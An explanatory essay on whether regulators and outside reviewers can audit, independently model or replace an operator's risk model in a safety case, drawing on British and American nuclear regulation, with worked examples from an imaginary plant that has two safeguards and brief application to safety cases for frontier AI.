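# Can regulators and third parties audit or replace an operator's own risk model in a safety case?

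## Safety cases, risk models and the ways an outsider can test them

A safety case is an organised written argument that draws on evidence to show why a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Companies in nuclear power, aviation and other hazardous industries write safety cases to show regulators, and themselves, that they have the danger under control. Some developers of advanced AI have started to do the same. Part of the argument usually rests on a risk model, which is a set of scenarios leading from a hazard to a harm, with an estimate of how likely and how severe each one is. The operator, the company that runs the system and makes the safety case, normally builds the risk model. It knows the system best but also has the most to gain from a favourable result, so people disagree about how far an outsider can test its model and whether the outsider should ever replace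 it.

### Who writes the case and who decides on it

In Europe, the norm in safety regulation used to be compliance with prescriptive codes. Kelly (2003), in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management*, described a marked shift of responsibility back to developers and operators, who now had to argue that their own systems were acceptably safe. In the major-hazard industries, the regulator sets goals and the operator has to demonstrate that it has effective means of meeting them. Conlin, Brabazon and Lee (2003), in *Exploring the Role and Content of the Safety Case*, give this demonstration as the main purpose of a safety case.

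Under a British nuclear site licence, the operator must produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) explains in *Safety cases*, its June 2026 guide for inspectors, that the operator owns the case because it carries the legal duties. The operator may hire consultants, but it needs its own staff who understand the assumptions and can act on the results. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles*, last revised in 2020, adds that the operator cannot delegate its prime responsibility for safety. The International Atomic Energy Agency, whose standards inform the British guidance, divides the work similarly: the operator carries out the assessment, someone independent verifies it, and the regulator receives it when a licensing decision requires it.

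In *Safety cases for frontier AI*, Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) apply this arrangement to the most capable general-purpose AI systems. The developer writes the case, an examiner inside or outside the company checks it, and a decision-maker, such as the board of directors or a regulator, decides whether to go ahead. Sometimes a regulator both checks the case and makes the decision. The system is presumed unsafe until the developer has argued convincingly that it is safe.

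### What the risk model contributes

Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave a definition of risk that writers on AI still use. An analyst has to answer three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what are the consequences? Each scenario *s* therefore comes with a probability *p* and a measure of damage *x*, and the risk is the whole set of these triplets:

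R = {(s₁, p₁, x₁), (s₂, p₂, x₂), …, (s_N, p_N, x_N)}

Kaplan and Garrick objected to reporting risk as probability multiplied by consequence, because a rare catastrophe and a frequent nuisance can have the same product even though they are different risks.

In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) describe risk modelling as two activities that belong together: building scenarios and estimating their likelihood and harm. They warn against mistaking a capability score, which measures what an AI model can do on a test, for the result. The score is an input to a risk model, and it leaves out who would misuse the AI model, against which target and by what route.

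The risk model serves as evidence in a safety case. ONR expects a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. For example, engineering calculations, experiments, operating experience and data on staff performance can support a claim that nuclear fuel keeps its integrity as a barrier in normal operation and in anticipated faults. In Touzet and colleagues' example, a developer claims that it has found, estimated and mitigated all the key hazards, and the risk model supports the first two parts of that claim. Test results, formal verification (a mathematical proof that a design meets its specification) and compliance with standards may be used as evidence alongside the model.

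Refuting the risk model therefore doesn't always refute the safety case, and a good risk model doesn't make up for weaknesses elsewhere in the case. Some critics think the safety case format itself invites confirmation bias. For the most hazardous plants, ONR's rules call for a separate analysis of severe accidents, partly because the other analyses, including the risk model, may be incorrect or incomplete.

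In AI, evidence is less directly linked to risk. Buhl and colleagues sketch a sample safety case in which the probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people must stay below one in ten million a year. The evidence includes capability evaluations, a report from outside testers who attack the system, expert consultation on which capabilities would cross a red line, and a forecast of later improvements. They offer the sketch only as an illustration and do not claim it would be sufficient. None of these items is itself a probability of mass death, so a risk model is needed to connect them to the limit.

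### A plant with two safeguards

In nuclear power, the risk model is usually a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), called probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) in Britain. It combines failure probabilities using event trees and fault trees, both of which appear in ONR's *Adequacy of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) modelling and supporting analysis* (2024). An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a loss of cooling, and branches at each safeguard depending on whether it works or fails. A fault tree starts from one failure, such as that of a backup pump, and uses AND and OR gates to break it down into the smaller failures that could cause it.

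Take an imaginary plant in which an initiating event occurs 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Safeguard A should stop it and fails 1 time in 100. Safeguard B stands behind A and fails 1 time in 20. An accident needs both to fail. If the two failures are independent, the operator can multiply:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00005 accidents a year

An accident rate of 0.00005 a year is one accident in 20,000 years. If the regulator's limit is 0.0001 a year, or one in 10,000 years, the plant passes by a factor of two.

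Now suppose the safeguards share a power supply, so that whatever disables A often disables B as well, and B fails half the time once A has failed. Dependence is the degree to which one safeguard's failure makes another's more likely, and here it raises the last factor from 0.05 to 0.5:

0.1 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.0005 accidents a year

The plant exceeds the limit by a factor of five. It would just meet the limit if B failed 1 time in 10 after a failure of A. That is only twice B's ordinary failure rate, so even a modest dependence between the two uses up the margin.

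The awkward part is that the ordinary test records of A and B can look the same in both cases.

| In 1,000 initiating events | Independent failures | B fails half the time once A has failed |
|---|---|---|
| Failures of A | 10 | 10 |
| Failures of B, if tested every time | 50 | 50 |
| Failures of both together | 0.5 | 5 |
| Accidents a year | 0.00005 | 0.0005 |

Only the third row shows the dependence, and the plant's operating experience will not provide the data for that row, because with one initiating event every ten years, A fails when needed only about once in a thousand years.

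### What a reviewer can do with the operator's number

A reviewer is anyone outside the operator who tests its risk model, whether a regulator, a consultant or a non-profit. The simplest test is to check the arithmetic. Here, multiplying the three figures again gives the same 0.00005. A real PSA includes a very large number of events, so checking it takes substantial work, and ONR wants independent verification of the computer codes, the datasets and the entry of data into the model. But checking the arithmetic cannot reveal the problem at the imaginary plant, because both calculations above are multiplied correctly.

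Checking the data and assumptions goes further. The reviewer asks where the 1 in 100 and the 1 in 20 came from, and whether the operator is justified in multiplying them. Multiplying them assumes that A and B fail independently, which separate tests of each cannot show. The reviewer has to look at wiring diagrams, maintenance rotas and room layouts, or at records of joint failures in similar plants. A fault tree helps if the operator has drawn it in enough detail, because a shared power supply then appears as a single failure that disables both safeguards.

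A model can pass both checks and still be wrong for the decision at hand. The operator's event tree gives a good estimate of how often staff will have to fall back on safeguard B, which is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in a thousand years, whether or not the failures are dependent. But it is a poor basis for comparing the plant with the accident limit until someone has established how dependent the failures are. The tree also assumes that both safeguards are in service. While A is out for maintenance, the accident rate is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, fifty times the limit. ONR addresses both problems by asking that PSA models suit their intended application and that the analysis cover every permitted operating state.

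In an audit, a reviewer examines the operator's own risk model, including its method, data, assumptions and use. The reviewer produces a list of objections but does not build a second model.

An independent model is one that the reviewer builds or owns and runs on the operator's system. Suppose a consultant collects fresh data for the imaginary plant and estimates 0.12 initiating events a year, with failure rates of 1 in 90 for safeguard A and 1 in 22 for safeguard B. Multiplying these gives about 0.00006 accidents a year, close to the operator's 0.00005. Both calculations multiply the failure rates, which assumes that the safeguards fail independently. If the safeguards share a power supply, both results are wrong by roughly a factor of ten, and their agreement makes people more confident in the wrong answer.

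So agreement between two models supports only the parts that the modellers worked out in different ways. In line with this, ONR asks, where possible, for independent checks "using diverse methods or analytical models" to supplement the original analysis. A consultant who had started from the wiring diagram, before seeing the operator's event tree, would have been more likely to find the shared supply.

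Regulators can also write a model or formula themselves and require every operator to use it, which is called a prescribed model. For two-safeguard plants, the rule might be that nobody may claim a failure rate better than 1 in 5 for a second safeguard after the first has failed. The imaginary plant's calculated risk is then 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.0002, which is too high to pass, and the reviewer no longer needs to argue with the operator about independence. However, the formula can be inaccurate because it applies the same figure of 1 in 5 to every operator, and that figure may be right for none of them. It overstates the risk fourfold where the safeguards really are independent, and understates it by a factor of two and a half where B fails half the time after the first safeguard has failed.

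Substitution means basing the decision on an independent or prescribed model instead of the operator's own. A regulator substitutes the consultant's model if it refuses the licence because the consultant's figure of 0.0005 is over the limit. If the regulator only asks the operator to explain why its own figure differs, the decision still rests on the operator's model, even though a second model has been run.

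### Three sources of subjectivity

None of these methods gets rid of judgement, which enters a risk model in at least three places.

The modeller first has to choose which scenarios to include. Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase a critic of the Reactor Safety Study, an early and much-debated analysis of nuclear accidents, who worried about the scenarios nobody had thought of rather than those on the list. They conceded that such lists are incomplete and proposed adding a residual category for everything else. This category also gets a probability, based on whatever evidence exists, including the fact that nothing in it has happened yet. This makes the gap visible, but somebody still has to choose the number. At the imaginary plant, the operator may have left out a fire that both starts an accident and destroys the two safeguards, and a reviewer who examines only the operator's scenarios will miss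 it too. If such fires occur 0.0002 times a year, the total rises to 0.00025 and the plant fails its safety criterion, even if A and B are perfectly independent in every other case.

The second source is the probabilities that experts assign. ONR prefers data from the facility itself, then generic data whose relevance the operator can justify. It accepts expert judgement only where neither exists, with the basis for the judgement recorded. AI developers have to rely on expert judgement much sooner. Touzet and colleagues point to the lack of historical data on new capabilities and recommend expert elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists. It may include training experts to calibrate their estimates, choosing a varied panel, and running several anonymous rounds in which members see one another's reasons and revise. Even a single estimate can change whether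 a plant meets the limit. If an expert puts B's failure rate at 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 20, the imaginary plant's figure rises to 0.000125, which is over the limit even with no dispute about dependence.

For Kaplan and Garrick, a probability of this kind measures a state of knowledge, so it can properly differ from one observer to the next. They give the example of a man in Los Angeles who did not know there was a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have seen no risk in reaching for his letters, while those who knew about the snake saw a great deal. They also quote the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who held that two ideal reasoners with exactly the same information must assign the same probability. If Jaynes is right, a gap between the operator's figure and the reviewer's means that one of them knows something the other does not, or that one of them has reasoned badly. Either side may have the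 missing information, since the operator knows its own plant and the reviewer may have seen the same safeguard fail at three others.

Dependence is the third source. An analyst can get the probability of every individual event right and still get the total wrong if those events depend on each other. ONR says a PSA should account for failures with a common cause and for dependencies between separate human actions, whether by the same worker or by different ones. AI systems also face people who deliberately adapt. Touzet and colleagues give the example of a system that detects phishing, the use of fraudulent messages to steal passwords. A simple model treats each attack as independent, with the same chance of success, but attackers learn from their failures, so an attempt that follows a hundred failures is more dangerous than the average suggests.

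Analysts who are unsure about dependence can assign a probability to each possibility. Someone who thinks independence 80 per cent likely at the imaginary plant, and gives the other 20 per cent to the case in which B fails half the time, gets an average of 0.00014 a year. That is over the limit, although the analyst thinks the plant probably meets it. Kaplan and Garrick would rather show the decision-maker the spread than a single average. That seems right in this case, because the average hides that whether the plant meets the limit depends entirely on one shared component. These choices mean that teams can differ widely over the same plant, and researchers in several fields have measured by how much.

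### What makes a model auditable

A reviewer can audit a risk model only if the operator has documented its assumptions and the reviewer can trace its data and reproduce its results.

An operator documents its assumptions when it writes down that it treated A and B as independent, and why. A reader can't tell from the expression 0.01 × 0.05 alone whether anyone considered independence. ONR also expects sensitivity studies, which show how much the result changes when an assumption changes. For the imaginary plant, a single line giving the result at a conditional failure rate of 0.5 would lead a competent reviewer to check the power supply.

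Data are traceable when the reviewer can follow the 1 in 20 back to a set of tests, with dates and conditions, or to named experts and their reasons. The symptoms of a poor safety case listed by ONR include an audit trail that readers struggle to follow and expert judgement without enough rigour or challenge. Since June 2026, ONR has also asked operators to be open about where they used AI, whether in drafting the case or in the safety analysis.

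A model is reproducible if a reviewer with the same inputs and the same version of the software gets the same output. ONR therefore wants version control, user guidelines, a description of the inputs and a statement of the range within which the model holds. Buhl and colleagues' sample case for AI has similar features on a small scale. It includes the script, method and results for each evaluation, and the names of the experts who set the red lines.

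Good records do not guarantee a good audit. In 2006 the Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan, and 14 service personnel died. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the independent review, examined the aircraft's safety case, and ONR reprints his list of common failings for its inspectors. One failing is that auditors tend to look at the process and neglect the substance. Such an auditor would confirm that the operator of the imaginary plant had recorded its independence assumption in the right format and with the right signature, but would not check whether the assumption was true.

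### Four views of what outsiders should do

The most familiar view is that the operator should build the risk model, because it knows the system and is responsible for it, and that outsiders should audit the model. Others think an audit stays too close to the operator's way of thinking, so the reviewer should run an independent model and be ready to act on the result. Supporters of prescribed models want every operator to use the same formula, accepting some loss of accuracy in return for results that regulators can compare and operators cannot easily manipulate. A fourth group distrusts all the numbers, whoever produces them, and wants fixed rules to limit which decisions can be based on any risk model.

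## The view that the operator should build the model and outsiders should check it

The main argument for this view is that a risk model is a working tool and the operator is the one who uses it. This argument doesn't assume that operators are candid about their own risks. ONR's *Use of probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) and probabilistic insights* (2024), a guide for inspectors who are not PSA specialists, lists a dozen ways a nuclear operator can use its PSA. Staff can use it to choose between design changes, decide how often to test a pump, plan which equipment may be out of service at the same time, and write emergency procedures. Comparing the result with the regulator's numerical targets is only one item on the list. A model kept at the regulator's office would be enough for that comparison but would help little with the other uses.

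British operators also have to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). This means making improvements until the cost of the next one is grossly disproportionate to the safety it would gain. An operator can't make that comparison without knowing how much each improvement would gain, and ONR describes PSA as the only tool that can put numbers on the relative importance of a plant's components and proposed modifications as a whole. At the imaginary plant with two safeguards, an operator that had drawn the fault tree itself could see the shared power supply and move safeguard B to a different supply. If a consultant handed over only the figure of 0.0005, the operator would know the plant fails but might not know what to change.

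Responsibility is another reason for the operator to build the model. If the regulator supplies the risk estimate and an accident follows, the operator can say that it relied on the regulator. The regulator is also badly placed to criticise an analysis it wrote. An International Atomic Energy Agency requirement, which ONR quotes, obliges the operator to ensure that any probabilistic assessment behind its decisions has appropriate quality and scope.

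### How the British regulator checks a PSA

A British nuclear operator must normally review its safety case in full every ten years. For complex and high-hazard plants, the case has to include a PSA, which ONR judges against its Safety Assessment Principles. Five of the principles deal directly with PSA. Under these, the operator should carry out a suitable and sufficient PSA, keep it in line with the plant's current design and operation, and cover all significant sources of radioactivity, all permitted operating states and all relevant initiating faults. The model should represent the plant adequately, and the operator should use it in design and operation. Further principles cover the validity of the data and calculations that support the model.

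ONR does not prescribe a method, so an operator may use techniques other than those in the guidance if they lead to equally valid results. The inspector then judges them on their merits. Inspectors have a long set of questions to work from. On initiating events, for example, they may ask whether the operator's list covers every source of radioactive material, whether it includes partial failures as well as total ones, and whether the operator recorded its reasons for dropping events as too unlikely to matter.

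Inspectors also look for excessive pessimism. An operator short of time may assume the worst about some component. If that assumption dominates the result, it makes it harder to see what the operator would gain by improving anything else. ONR therefore wants best estimates wherever possible, and warns that conservative assumptions can severely compromise decisions based on the PSA.

When ONR examines a new reactor design, it can respond to a problem in several ways, depending on how serious it is and whether the designer can solve it yet. These responses appear in ONR's *Step 4 Assessment of Probabilistic Safety Analysis* (2017), its report on the PSA for a Japanese design.

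| Response | When ONR uses it | What has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory query | Reviewers need information or an explanation | The designer answers |
| Regulatory observation | There is a potential shortfall | The designer takes action and does new work |
| Regulatory issue | There is a significant safety shortfall | The designer resolves it before ONR accepts the design |
| Assessment finding | A significant shortfall remains at the end but does not undermine the general case | The future licensee must resolve it, and ONR monitors progress |
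| Minor shortfall | Mostly documents and processes need improvement | The future licensee is expected to fix it without direct monitoring |

### The assessment of the UK ABWR

Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy submitted the UK Advanced Boiling Water Reactor (UK ABWR) in 2013 for Generic Design Assessment, in which ONR examines a design before looking at a particular site. ONR assesses the designer's claims, then the arguments for them, then the evidence.

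At the second of these stages, ONR's inspector found shortfalls in every technical area of the PSA. A significant number of initiating events were missing or not explicitly considered. The fire and flood analyses covered only a reactor at power and left out shutdown and the spent fuel pool. Hitachi-GE had also grouped failures of support systems, such as cooling water, so broadly that it was unclear what had started the accident, which made the PSA unlikely to reveal particular weaknesses. The inspector had no confidence that the team behind the PSA could deliver an adequate one without significant improvements. In July 2015 ONR raised a regulatory issue, which Hitachi-GE had to deal with before the design could be accepted.

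Hitachi-GE, not ONR, wrote the new PSA. The company revised its programme, strengthened its PSA capability, brought in outside experts to review the work, and submitted the first part at the end of September 2015. The reviewers sent more queries and held workshops with the company, which revised the model again in January and June 2016.

For the review, a specialist from the consultancy Corporate Risk Associates joined the inspector's team, and three other firms took on parts of the work. Jensen Hughes reviewed most of the PSA in depth, ABS Consulting looked at earthquakes and other external hazards, and AMEC looked at the strength of the containment. The reviewers examined a sample of the fault trees, event trees and data, which the inspector considered large enough to be representative. In May 2017 the inspector also went to Japan to see how Hitachi-GE's procedures worked. ONR's team also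 quantified the PSA independently, and a contractor ran some severe accident scenarios using a different computer code.

Even after the revisions, the reviewers found initiating events that Hitachi-GE should have included. One was a software error that sets off plant systems by mistake and also freezes the logic that should start the safety systems. This is an extreme form of dependence, because one fault both starts the accident and disables the protection. The PSA also lacked some shared failures of electrical equipment, smaller pipe breaks outside the containment, and a loss of all external cooling water, for example from a blocked intake.

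The inspector asked Hitachi-GE to rerun its model to see how much such shortfalls mattered. The results below concern the large release frequency (how often an accident would release a large amount of radioactivity) for accidents that start inside the plant while the reactor is at power.

| Change to the model | Effect on the large release frequency |
|---|---|
| Treat every loss of a support system as a sudden reactor trip instead of an orderly manual shutdown | +6% |
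| Give no credit for certain back-up batteries, whose life Hitachi-GE had probably overstated | +3% |
| Limit the credit for water-injection systems inside the reactor building after pipe breaks outside the containment | +20% |
| Include software errors that freeze the safety logic | Small, mainly because Hitachi-GE assumed a low probability for them without justifying it |

These accidents make up about 3 per cent of the plant's total large release frequency, so the 20 per cent increase raises the total by less than 1 per cent. The loss of cooling water may matter more, because Hitachi-GE's own sensitivity study suggested that it could contribute significantly to the risk at a real site.

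Supporters' best example is the fire analysis, in which Hitachi-GE used its own PSA to find a weakness and change the design. The PSA showed that fire could spread through a back-up building across barriers with no fire rating, damage cables and cause relief valves to open when they should not. The designers added fire-rated barriers. After this and other refinements, the estimated frequency of large releases from fires fell by a factor of about six, from 0.0000016 to 0.00000027 a year. However, much of the reduction came from the credit given to the new barriers, which Hitachi-GE had not yet substantiated. ONR left that work to the future licensee as an assessment finding.

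Hitachi-GE estimated the total frequency of accidents that would kill 100 or more people at 0.0000021 a year, or about one in 480,000 years. ONR's policy is that new reactors should meet its basic safety level, which is one in 100,000 years for such accidents, and strive for an objective of one in 10 million. The inspector overstated the margin by describing the estimate as approximately an order of magnitude below the basic level, when it is lower by a factor of a little under five. The estimate is also 21 times the objective, so the inspector paid extra attention to whether Hitachi-GE had made the risk as low as reasonably practicable.

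By December 2017 ONR had closed the regulatory issue and judged the PSA adequate for this stage of the design, with 11 assessment findings and 18 minor shortfalls. One finding requires the licensee to look for common causes that could disable several different systems, and another requires it to explain why the average from a simulation of the uncertainties differs so much from the single figure that Hitachi-GE reported. These are substantial matters to postpone, but some depend on details that the design did not yet contain, and the inspector wanted the work on remaining safety improvements addressed before anyone poured concrete for the nuclear part of the plant.

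### Peer review and the intelligent customer

Another outsider should read a PSA before the regulator does. ONR expects an independent peer review and refers inspectors to the PRA standards of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) as one example of what this should involve. Hitachi-GE said that its outside experts followed the standard that ASME publishes with the American Nuclear Society and also considered ONR's guide.

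A published standard gives every reviewer the same criteria, which makes it easier for a regulator to rely on a review by industry specialists instead of going through each plant's model again. The UK ABWR case suggests some caution about relying completely on such a review. Experts had reviewed each technical area of the PSA, but ONR's team still had to ask for missing events to be added. The inspector also couldn't tell from the submission which of the experts' comments remained open. Hitachi-GE replied that it had dealt with most of them and that the rest would have little effect on the conclusions. A regulator that relies on peer review at least needs to see the unresolved comments and the reasons for leaving them unresolved.

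Consultants can also do much of the modelling, but the operator may then own a PSA that nobody on its staff understands. The British rule guards against this by requiring an operator to have its own staff who understand the assumptions. The industry calls such an operator an "intelligent customer". The operator of the imaginary plant could hire someone to draw its fault trees, but one of its own engineers should be able to explain why the failure rates of A and B were multiplied.

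The UK ABWR shows what can go wrong without such people, because the designer built the model and a later licensee would have to run the plant. Hitachi-GE assumed that the builders would use basaltic concrete, which gives off little carbon monoxide if molten fuel erodes it, and so argued that the plant did not need a carbon monoxide detector. A licensee unaware of this assumption could choose a different concrete and undermine the argument without changing the PSA. ONR therefore wanted the licensee to receive the list of assumptions and a log of the work that Hitachi-GE had left for later.

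ONR applied a similar rule to its own contractors. They worked under the inspector's supervision, and the inspector made the final judgement.

### Does the reviewer inherit the operator's omissions?

The main objection is that an auditor who begins with the operator's event trees tends to see the plant as the operator does. If the event trees omit an accident, like the fire at the imaginary plant, the auditor has no entry to challenge. Critics conclude that the auditor should start from scratch or from its own model, such as those the US nuclear regulator keeps.

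The UK ABWR review partly answers this. ONR's reviewers found accidents missing from the PSA by comparing it with material outside it. Hitachi-GE had already identified the software error in its reply to another regulatory observation, but had not carried it over into the PSA. An American handbook of failure data listed a possible pipe failure in the high-pressure cooling system. The reviewers also compared the company's physical calculations with published analyses of other boiling water reactors. An audit can go beyond the operator's ideas if the reviewers know similar plants and have good records to compare the operator's model with.

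The reply is weaker on how much each omission matters. The inspector checked Hitachi-GE's sensitivity studies and added qualitative arguments, but the company had run the studies and chosen many of the inputs. For example, software faults seemed to have little effect because the company had assumed they were improbable. The inspector noticed this and judged that such faults could still affect the risk. An independent modeller would also have had trouble modelling them, since the design of the control system was incomplete, but could at least have chosen the probability without starting from the company's figure.

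Reviewers also can't tell from the omissions they find how many they have missed. ONR's inspector remarked that a long list of shortfalls doesn't necessarily compromise an analysis of this size, especially after an extensive review. That is fair, but the reviewers worked from a sample and were still finding missing events after a major revision, so they are unlikely to have found them all.

Whether omitted accidents matter depends on the decision. The UK ABWR would exceed the basic safety level for accidents with 100 or more deaths only if the omitted accidents were together nearly four times as frequent as all those in the model. An audit can give reasonable confidence about a margin that large. It gives less confidence about which improvement to make next, because one omitted accident can change the order of priorities even if it barely changes the total risk.

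### The same division of labour for AI

Touzet and colleagues describe a similar arrangement for advanced AI as one coherent option. Regulators would require developers to build risk models from scenarios and account for dependence. Independent experts would audit the models. Regulators would then compare the results with thresholds fixed in advance when deciding whether to certify an AI system for deployment. Developers would have to estimate real-world harm, such as economic damage or the number of lives affected, and its probability.

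Much of the nuclear argument also applies to AI. The developer has the AI model and the staff who trained it, while outside researchers often lack access to the model's weights, the numerical values that determine its behaviour. Touzet and colleagues also want developers to update their risk models as new test results, incidents and capabilities appear. An outsider who built a separate risk model would depend on the developer for most of that information and probably receive it late.

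The reply to the main objection applies less well to AI. A nuclear reviewer can consult failure records, lists of known initiating events and analyses of similar reactors, while an AI auditor has far less to check the developer's scenarios against. Touzet and colleagues acknowledge that an exhaustive set of scenarios is difficult to build for a general-purpose technology, and suggest concentrating on those that contribute most to the risk. But choosing those scenarios requires some idea of what the full set contains. If the developer chooses them and the auditor has no other source, the auditor may well miss the same scenarios the developer missed.

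The proposal also leaves most of the institutional questions open. Touzet and colleagues ask whether risk modelling should be mandatory, who would mandate it and who would set the standards. They also ask who should do the modelling and be responsible for it, who should audit it, whether the results should be public, and whether AI needs an international body like those for nuclear power and aviation. The independent experts in their example therefore only illustrate how auditing could work. They leave the level of acceptable risk to democratic deliberation, but their regulator could not apply a threshold until someone had chosen one.

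An audit also needs a model complete enough to examine. Touzet and colleagues surveyed public work on AI risk and found that scenarios usually covered one kind of danger and often left out part of the path from hazard to harm, while most attempts at estimation only measured capabilities. An auditor given such material would be in much the same position as the British inspector who judged in 2015 that the PSA was not ready for detailed assessment. The inspector could send the PSA back because Hitachi-GE needed ONR's acceptance for its design. An auditor without a regulator's support could publish its objections, but the developer could still deploy the system.

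## The view that a reviewer should run a model of its own

People who find auditing too weak want the regulator to make its own estimate of the risk. They argue first that a modeller who starts from the plant's drawings is more likely than an auditor to find an omission, such as the shared power supply at the imaginary plant, because the modeller has to decide at every step what belongs in the model.

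A second model also helps a regulator that disagrees with the operator. In the UK ABWR review, the British inspector had to ask Hitachi-GE to rerun its PSA to learn how much the shortfalls mattered. A regulator with a working model can change a disputed assumption and see how the results change. It can also treat every plant alike, which is hard for an auditor reviewing dozens of models built in different ways.

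The Federal Reserve runs its own models in its stress tests of large American banks. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps its own PRA, called a Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) model, for every commercial reactor it regulates.

### What the SPAR models contain

SPAR grew out of two sets of simplified event trees from the early 1980s. By 2015, according to the NRC's *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*, the agency had 75 models for the 99 reactors then operating. Each links event trees to fault trees and follows an accident up to reactor core damage. All 75 covered accidents that start inside the plant while the reactor is at power, but only 22 also covered fires and external hazards such as earthquakes and high winds.

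Each model describes one plant, but all of them use the same naming rules, logical structure and standard data on initiating events, equipment failures and human error. Analysts can replace a standard figure when it doesn't suit a particular plant or event. Someone who has learned one model can therefore work with any of the others. Plant owners, by contrast, use at least four different software packages, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017).

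SPAR fault trees are generally less detailed than the owners', but some SPAR models are more sophisticated about common-cause failures, support systems and the loss of outside power. These are the parts of a risk model where dependence between failures enters, so the simpler model may be better at spotting a shared power supply.

### How the NRC checks its own models

A second model is useful only if it describes the real plant. The NRC adopted a quality assurance plan for SPAR in 2006, and its staff compare the models with the owners' PRAs, using site visits or information the owners supply. They compare the total frequency of core damage, the chance of damage after each kind of initiating event, and the combinations of failures that contribute most. In 2010 the staff, with help from industry experts, reviewed a representative model for each of the two main American reactor types against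 the ASME standard. The reviewers praised the models' structure and asked for improvements, and the NRC had made the high-priority ones by August 2015.

Analysts check a model again when they apply it to a particular event, using checklists in the NRC's *Risk Assessment of Operational Events Handbook* (2010). They ask whether the owner has recently modified the plant or its procedures, whether standby equipment was set up as the model assumes, and whether one system could damage another, as when a fire sprinkler soaks electrical equipment. They also look for simplifications, such as an event tree that covers only one of several parallel support systems. The handbook warns that a completed checklist is not sufficient evidence that the model is good.

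Comparing SPAR with the owners' PRAs improves the models but can also make them less independent. The NRC built its fire model for the Vogtle plant in Georgia by taking the thousands of fire sequences in the owner's model and merging similar ones. If the owner overlooked a fire scenario, the NRC probably did too, so agreement between the two models on fires is weak evidence that either is right. Each plant's SPAR manual lists the remaining differences from the owner's PRA, and a reviewer may learn more from that list than from matching totals.

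### Rating an inspection finding

When NRC inspectors find a deficiency, the agency rates its seriousness as green, white, yellow or red. Green means very low safety significance, and about 99 per cent of findings are green, according to the NRC's *Improving Oversight and Inspection Programs* (2025). White means low to moderate significance, and yellow and red are worse. The NRC uses the ratings to help decide how closely to oversee the plant.

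For findings that need a detailed risk analysis, analysts use SPAR to calculate the risk twice, once for the plant in its normal state and once with the deficiency. The difference is the risk the deficiency added. This result is one input to the rating, because the Commission's policy since 1999 has been to weigh numerical results together with other factors.

Suppose an inspector at the imaginary plant discovers that safeguard B was out of order for a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. During that time, any failure of A after an initiating event would have led to an accident:

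0.1 × 0.01 × 1 = 0.001 accidents a year

The normal rate is 0.00005, so the increase is 0.00095 a year. Over a tenth of a year, this adds 0.000095, or about 1 in 10,500, to the chance of an accident.

The owner objects that its staff could have started B by hand nine times out of ten. The accident rate with B out of order would then have been 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year, an increase of only 0.00005 a year. Over the five weeks, the added chance of an accident would have been 0.000005, or 1 in 200,000. The regulator's figure is 19 times the owner's entirely because of one assumption about the staff, since both sides used the same event tree and the same equipment failure rates.

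The handbook tells analysts how to test an assumption like this. They check whether analysis or testing has shown that the manual start would work throughout the accident, and whether the necessary instruments and supporting systems would be available. They also check whether staff could have reached the equipment in those conditions, and whether the written procedure and training existed at the time. The regulator should keep its own figure if the owner wrote the procedure after the inspector's visit, but move towards the owner's if operators had a tested procedure and had trained for it. Both sides can settle the dispute with evidence about the plant, without deciding whose model is better in general.

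Some people in the industry call SPAR conservative, meaning that it gives a higher likelihood of core damage than the owners' PRAs do. NRC staff told the NRC Office of the Inspector General that a lack of detail does not necessarily make a model conservative, and that the gaps come largely from differences in input assumptions and in the boundaries of each analysis. The imaginary plant supports the staff's first point. Including the shared power supply in the model makes the normal accident rate ten times as high, but the increase when B breaks down is smaller, at 0.00005 over the five weeks instead of 0.000095. B was already less useful in that model, so losing it adds less risk.

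The NRC comes close to replacing the owner's model when it rates findings, since it relies mainly on its own model, SPAR. But when an owner applies to change the terms of its licence, the owner's PRA supports the application and has to meet the NRC's requirements for technical adequacy. The NRC maintains SPAR under a different programme, with its own quality controls. Owners can fairly ask why the NRC should use a model held to a different standard to judge how serious their mistakes are.

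In January 2017 one owner asked the NRC to rate deficiencies with the owner's model whenever that model was more detailed, had passed peer review, and differed significantly from the NRC's. The request has some logic, because the extra detail may explain the difference. But such a rule would remove the independent model from the decision in cases where it disagreed with the owner's.

### The 2015 comparison

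How far apart are the two sets of numbers in practice? Lochbaum (2015), in *Atomic Speedometers*, compared them for yellow and red findings since 2000. He directed the nuclear safety project at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group. He likened the owner's PRA to a car's speedometer and SPAR to a police radar gun, and gave each pair of results as two speeds. Dividing one speed by the other gives these ratios:

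| Finding | NRC's estimate as a multiple of the owner's |
|---|---|
| Oconee, standby shutdown facility | 2 |
| Indian Point 2, steam generator tube leak | 4.3 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling system valve ("high") | 4.4 |
| Palo Verde, gas in emergency cooling pipes | 6.6 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, flooding | 6.9 |
| Fort Calhoun, electrical trip contactor | 7.1 |
| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped generator part, effect on unit 1 | 12.5 |
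| Arkansas Nuclear One, dropped generator part, effect on unit 2 | 15.6 |
| Fort Calhoun, flooding | 38 |
| Monticello, flooding | 40 |
| Browns Ferry, cooling system valve ("low") | 100 |
| Watts Bar, flooding | 779 |

The NRC's estimate is higher in every row, and the median ratio is about ten. Lochbaum concluded that the models are useless for decisions until their results come closer together. For example, the NRC has a chart for deciding whether a plant may take on extra risk, based on both the existing risk and the increase. If the two sides disagree about the increase by a factor of 40, they may well place the same plant in different regions of the chart.

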